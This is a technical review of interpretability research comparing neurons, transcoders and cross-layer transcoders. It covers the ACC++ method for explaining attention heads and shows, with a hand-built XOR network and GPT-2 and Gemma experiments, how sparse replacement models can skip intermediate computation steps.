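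*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses a sorting task to compare how interpretable neurons and transcoder features are. A language model reads ten texts that activate one unit (a neuron or a feature) and ten that activate another, then decides which of the two units a new text belongs to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be wrong on a prompt that activates it only moderately.

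A transcoder can make a circuit easier to read. For example, three neurons in layer 22 help Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red", but none of them represents only red. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". One of the researchers' transcoders has features whose strongest examples contain only the word "red", and two of these features are approximately weighted sums of a few neurons. A neuron circuit contains the same information, but the reader has to combine the neurons to see it.

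Broader tests gave conflicting results, so it is unclear how often such combinations matter. The researchers looked for single units that could detect 113 properties of text, such as its sentiment or language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron beat the best transcoder feature on 79 properties and lost on 15, and the other 19 were near-ties. However, transcoders were much better at representing common two-word phrases such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the example that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, compared with none for the chosen neuron. Small groups of neurons could still detect the phrases with high accuracy, so the information was present but spread across several neurons.

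Transcoders differ a lot on this test. The rate was 21.7% for one trained on Qwen3-4B and 2.6% for another with a different training objective.

### Splitting what an attention head reads

RelP holds attention patterns fixed, so circuits scored with it don't explain why a head attends to a token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a method for explaining this. ACC++ uses the original heads and, unlike Lorsa, has no trained parts. It improves on attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella published in 2025.

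A head's score for a pair of tokens is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, up to a constant. Franco and colleagues expand it in two ways at once. They write the residual stream $x_i$ as the sum of the outputs $o_m$ of all earlier components. They also use the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$, which splits the matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $s_k$. The score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_m \sum_k (o_m\cdot u_k)\,s_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

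Each combination of a component $m$ and a direction $k$ is a candidate signal. ACC++ takes the directions from the head's own weights, whereas Kamath and colleagues split the same score into pairs of SAE features. For models with rotary position embeddings, ACC++ rotates the token vectors first, so one decomposition per head works at all positions.

To find the signals that cause a head to attend to a token, ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank candidate signals by their effect on the attention weight after softmax. It then removes signals, starting with the highest ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. It does this separately for the token that attends and for the tokens competing for attention.

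Measuring a signal's effect on the attention weight after softmax avoids the common mistake of crediting signals that raise every token's score equally. Suppose two tokens have scores of 6 and 3, so the first gets 95% of the attention. Signal A adds 4 to the first score and nothing to the second, while signal B adds 2 to both. Removing B leaves scores of 4 and 1, and the first token still gets 95%. Removing A leaves 2 and 3, and the first token's share drops to 27%, so only A explains why the head attends to it.

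ACC++ builds the full circuit by repeating this search. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, finds the signals behind their attention, and then does the same for the components that wrote those signals. This takes one run of the model per prompt and no contrasting prompt.

### Circuits for one prompt at a time

The table gives average circuit sizes for single IOI prompts.

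| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

On the greater-than task, the circuits for GPT-2 small averaged 45 nodes and 81 edges. Most signals in all these circuits use a single direction of the head's weights.

These reductions are large, but they are measured at a fixed effect on attention rather than fixed behavioural faithfulness. An ACC++ circuit contains signals whose removal would redirect a head's attention, but the circuit may not reproduce the answer when run alone. Franco and colleagues do report that removing sets of signals often measurably affects performance on IOI, even though it barely changes the residual stream, and that the circuits overlap strongly with those found by patching methods.

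Tracing prompts separately also revealed variation that a single circuit for the whole task would hide. The researchers used 15 sentence templates, each with the two names introduced in either order, and compared which signals the circuits shared. The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two families that depended on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M formed many smaller families that depended on the wording.

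The two families in GPT-2 small use many of the same heads, but Name Mover head 9.9 receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition heads in the original IOI circuit, writes a matching signal at the last word, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". If the sentence instead repeats the second name, the answer is the first item in the pair. This signal can't identify that item, so head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

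This is good evidence that one head can perform the same function in response to different signals. Head 9.9 would be the same node in both cases in a dense circuit, but the labeled edges distinguish the two cases. Circuits for translated IOI prompts varied in a similar way. In the multilingual model mGPT, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components, but some of the signals were specific to one language.

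It is less certain whether people can trust the labels. For 100 IOI prompts, a language model described each signal based on texts where the signal was strong. A language model judge then used the description to try to tell such texts from random ones. The researchers count a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random ones.

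| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Median accuracy of the judge | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Interpretable signals | 63% | 50% | 31% |

An earlier study found a median of 0.76 for SAE features, so the signals are harder to describe than these learned features, particularly in Gemma, the largest of the three models. The threshold for "interpretable" is also low, and the researchers say it is meant to separate signal from noise, not to measure the quality of a description.

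ACC++ also doesn't trace why an MLP layer wrote a signal, so each path ends when it reaches one.

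## When the replacement computes the answer by a different route

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the original produces them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week research project published on the forum LessWrong, gives a clear example. The researchers set the weights of a tiny network by hand, so they knew its circuit, and then trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on it. The CLT reproduced the network's outputs but represented its two-step circuit as a set of one-step paths.

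### A network with a known circuit

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

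$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Suppose $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are $-1$. Then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1, so the expression is true. If $d$ changes to 1, $g$ drops to 0 and so does $i$. The true path is

$$(a,b)\to(e,f)\to i \leftarrow (g,h)\leftarrow(c,d).$$

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the connection between the two layers is easy to cut without changing anything else. Cutting it breaks the network, which confirms that the second layer depends on the first layer's results.

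The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it stopped using its second-layer features altogether, and eight first-layer features did all the work. Four of them each respond to one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and write the correct outputs for both layers. The other four each respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel the matching values. The CLT's paths are therefore

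$$(a,b,c,d)\to(e,f,g,h) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a,b,c,d)\to i.$$

Single-layer transcoders also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but they kept both steps. A single-layer transcoder can produce $i$ only with a feature in the second layer, and the trained one read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

Two simplified, hand-built versions show how the shortcut can lower the number of active features. The two-step version has one feature for each of the five neurons. The one-step version has one for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one XOR is true. For example, the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 on the input above and 0 on the other 15. When active, it writes $e$ and $g$ to the first layer's output and $i$ to the second's.

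| Type of input | Number of inputs | Active features, two steps | Active features, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The one-step version needs 12 features instead of 5, but the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, so a larger lookup table does not increase the penalty.

The trained networks don't show this saving directly, because the CLT and the single-layer transcoders that the researchers analysed in detail both had about two active features per input. The experiment shows that training can produce the shortcut, but the argument that sparsity favours it is based on the form of the loss.

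The JumpReLU penalty is lower for one merged feature that writes to many layers than for a separate feature at each layer. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which grows slowly as layers are added. Nine vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of 3. If the activation times the constant $c$ is 0.1, the merged feature adds $\tanh(0.3) \approx 0.29$ to the penalty, and nine separate features add $9\tanh(0.1) \approx 0.90$.

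The researchers suggest adding up the nine lengths instead. They haven't tested this, but a reader who tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh function may be the reason. With the lengths added up, the merged feature's penalty is still only $\tanh(0.9) \approx 0.72$, and for strong activations the penalty levels off at 1 whether or not the lengths are added up.

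Lookup tables become impractical as problems grow. With ten XORs instead of two, the two-step version would need 21 features and the one-step version more than a million. The researchers acknowledge that this growth may force CLTs for real language models to keep intermediate steps. The CLT graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku did keep one, the Texas step between Dallas and Austin.

### Disagreement in language models

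The researchers trained CLTs and single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active in each. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the single-layer transcoders, the numbers were similar across layers, even though the researchers also trained these together on a summed loss. This rules out the explanation that the first layer's activations need more features.

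They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. In the CLT graphs, nearly all the positive contributions came from features in the first two layers, whereas in the single-layer graphs every layer contributed a similar amount. These results fit the theory but can't confirm it, because a CLT that correctly merges a long chain of repeated features also moves their contributions to an early layer. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma also came from different projects, so other differences in training may partly explain the results.

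The most specific difference between the single-layer and CLT graphs concerns the MIT license, a standard software license that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The single-layer graph has two groups of late features that together produce "sell". One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another such verb. The CLT graph also has a "say sell" feature, but its inputs come mostly from first- and second-layer features that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the CLT graph.

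The two graphs suggest different accounts of memorisation. In the single-layer graph, general grammar accounts for much of the output, and a few memorised connections correct it. In the CLT graph, the model looks up the memorised text.

Some evidence suggests that the verb-list features matter. They fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 controls. Reversing them at 0.7 times their normal strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". It had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up, which the model can't have memorised.

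This makes it likely that the CLT left out something the model uses, but not that the whole single-layer graph is right. As a reader objected, the missing features could be an ordinary gap in one CLT. The researchers replied that the loss encourages such gaps and that they are working on more examples. They also accept that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the single-layer transcoders wrong. They still call the language-model evidence preliminary in the ICML 2026 abstract of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

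### Single-layer transcoders can be wrong too

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example of a single-layer transcoder that learns the wrong mechanism. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input using two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns these same units.

Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this input and produces all three outputs at once, although the original layer processes this input the same way as any other. The feature lowers the sparsity penalty because only one feature is active on that input instead of three.

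Suppose the memorised feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and writes its value to all three outputs. On $(1, 1, 1)$ it gives $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct. On $(0.9, 1, 1)$ it gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, whereas the original layer gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$. A graph that used this feature would wrongly show every output depending on every input.

One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the original layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. In Olah's toy model, this removed the memorised feature, but some of the others remained slightly distorted. He describes the results as very preliminary, and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, the layer's response will include side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

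Olah also points out that there is a limit to how much a single-layer transcoder can diverge from the model's computation, because it has to reproduce the model's state after each layer using that layer's actual input. A CLT has to match the same states, but it can skip a step more easily because its early features can supply later states directly.

### Greater-than, traced again

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a CLT on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, a real model whose circuit for this task was partly known. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the start year and suppress years before it. The CLT had 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active per token, and reached 59% token accuracy.

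Goodfire traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the strongest direct effect on the ten most likely answers. The researchers then changed the start year and measured which answers each feature promoted.

The CLT recovered much of what one would expect. The strongest input to the answer "18" was a feature that fires before later years in texts full of dates, in one case before a year written in Roman numerals. Another feature fires before the largest number in a series, including series of prices and percentages.

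The features were less tidy than the neurons, though. The one that contributed most to "18" mainly promotes years above 60 whatever the start year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another has an effect only when the start year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is 11. One influential feature promotes small numbers, roughly the opposite of what the task requires. Others promote even numbers after odd ones, or multiples of five. The even-number feature also fires before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire interprets it as a general representation of opposites.

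Because of these differences, Goodfire suggests that sparse replacements may break up a computation differently from the original model. Its researchers say the narrowest features look like special-case lookups, which the CLT also used to solve the XOR problem.

The experiment doesn't show that the CLT skipped a step, although the resemblance suggests it. Goodfire chose all the features from one prompt, whereas the original study combined many prompts, so a wider selection might have given a cleaner circuit. The measurement also adds up only what a feature writes directly towards each answer and ignores its effects through later features, so a feature that seems not to depend on the start year could still do so indirectly. Goodfire cautions that this measurement was designed for ordinary transformers and may not suit CLTs. A fairer test would apply the same selection and measurements to single-layer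 transcoders, then use interventions in GPT-2 to decide between them.

### Which checks catch a skipped step

Comparing outputs doesn't show whether a replacement computes the answer by a different route. In the XOR network, both replacements give the right answer on all 16 inputs. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar behaviour for CLTs and single-layer transcoders when they replace the MLPs, so comparing outputs wouldn't reveal a difference in their circuits there either.

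Unusual inputs provide a stricter test. For example, when $a = 2$, $b = -1$, and $c = d = 0$, the original network gives $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but in the one-step version built by hand, no feature fires and $i = 0$. A reader suggested a test of this kind for the trained CLT. The researchers liked the idea but noted that it can't settle the matter, because two networks can multiply all numbers correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication. The reader replied that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. That standard is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it isn't enough for learning whether a model performs an intermediate calculation.

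Low reconstruction error doesn't show that the replacement computes the answer by the same route either, since the CLT's error on the XOR network was zero. Even in the sparse model Korznikov and colleagues built, a transcoder with 1% error recovered the true output directions rather loosely.

Graph scores can make the problem worse. A perfect reconstruction has no error nodes, so both versions of the XOR circuit would get the maximum score. When reconstruction is imperfect, leaving out a real step can raise the replacement score, which tends to be higher when paths are shorter. Ameisen and colleagues found a large gap in replacement scores between CLTs and single-layer transcoders, but we can't tell from that gap which graph is closer to the original model.

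Interventions in the original model can catch the fault, depending on where they are made. Ameisen and colleagues hold MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers when they intervene, which can hide a skipped step. In the XOR network, removing the feature for the input above from both layers would set $e$, $g$ and $i$ to zero. The one-step graph predicts the same result, so it would pass the test.

A better test removes only $e$ and $g$, after the first layer, and lets the second layer run normally. In the original network, $i$ drops to 0, but in the one-step version it stays at 1 because the second layer doesn't use $e$ or $g$. The researchers recommend this kind of test, which disrupts the information passed between layers instead of removing a single neuron.

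In a language model, it is hard to know which intermediate value to remove, because the CLT graph doesn't show it. Comparing the graph with one from single-layer transcoders can suggest candidates, as it did with the verb-list features. If the two graphs disagree, at least one is incomplete or wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both methods reward sparse activity and could share a mistake such as Olah's memorised feature. The missing value may also be in a layer whose neurons clearly matter but where the CLT has few or no active features.

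Researchers can be certain that a replacement model computes an answer the same way as the original only if they already know the original's circuit, and they mostly have known circuits for small models built for this purpose. They can use these models to test whether a method can find the right mechanism, but they can't assume it did so in a larger model.

### When a shorter path is a fair summary

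The purpose of a CLT is to merge repeated features, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) defends this as a way to make graphs less redundant. Ameisen and colleagues add that in a long chain of Copenhagen features, a single missing feature can prevent a researcher from tracing the path further back, and merging the features avoids that risk.

Merging three layers into one feature that writes to all of them is a good summary if each layer adds to the same Copenhagen direction in response to the same input. But if the first layer produces "Texas" and a later one uses it to produce "Austin", a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is an error, and would lead a researcher to expect that replacing "Texas" with "California" between those layers would change nothing.

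The LessWrong researchers suggest comparing the direction of a layer's output with the direction of what a later layer computes from it. If the two are nearly at right angles, the earlier output is a separate step and not an early copy of the later result.

Some chains fall between these cases. Suppose the first layer adds 1 to the Copenhagen direction, and two later layers each add another 1 only because they detect the first. A merged feature gives the right total of 3. But if a researcher removes the first layer's contribution before the later layers run, the original total falls to 0, while the merged feature predicts 2. The label "Copenhagen" is still right, so the graph fairly describes what information the model uses, but it is unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions between those layers.

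### Does the same problem affect attention?

The LessWrong study didn't examine attention, so what follows is reasoning and not an experimental result.

Lorsa, the sparse substitute for attention, writes only to the layer it replaces. An early Lorsa head therefore can't supply a later layer's output the way an early CLT feature can, so an entire attention step is less likely to disappear from the graph.

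A Lorsa head can produce the right output by a different computation from the original model's. For example, an induction head uses a signal written by an earlier head to decide where to attend. If the residual stream also contains another signal that usually points to the same token, Lorsa could learn to use that one instead, and its output would still match on most text. The graph would then explain the attention pattern incorrectly. Removing the earlier head's signal from the original model, while letting the later head's attention pattern change, would reveal the mistake.

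He and colleagues suggested a cross-layer version of Lorsa to merge units repeated across layers, but it would probably bring back the incentive to skip steps. Suppose one head copies a name from token A to token B, and a head in the next layer copies it from B to C. A cross-layer head could read the name at A and write it to the later layer's output at C, with no active unit at B. This would use one fewer active unit, but the graph would no longer show that the name passed through B. Changing the name at B between the two layers would change what arrives at C in the original model, but the graph would predict no effect.
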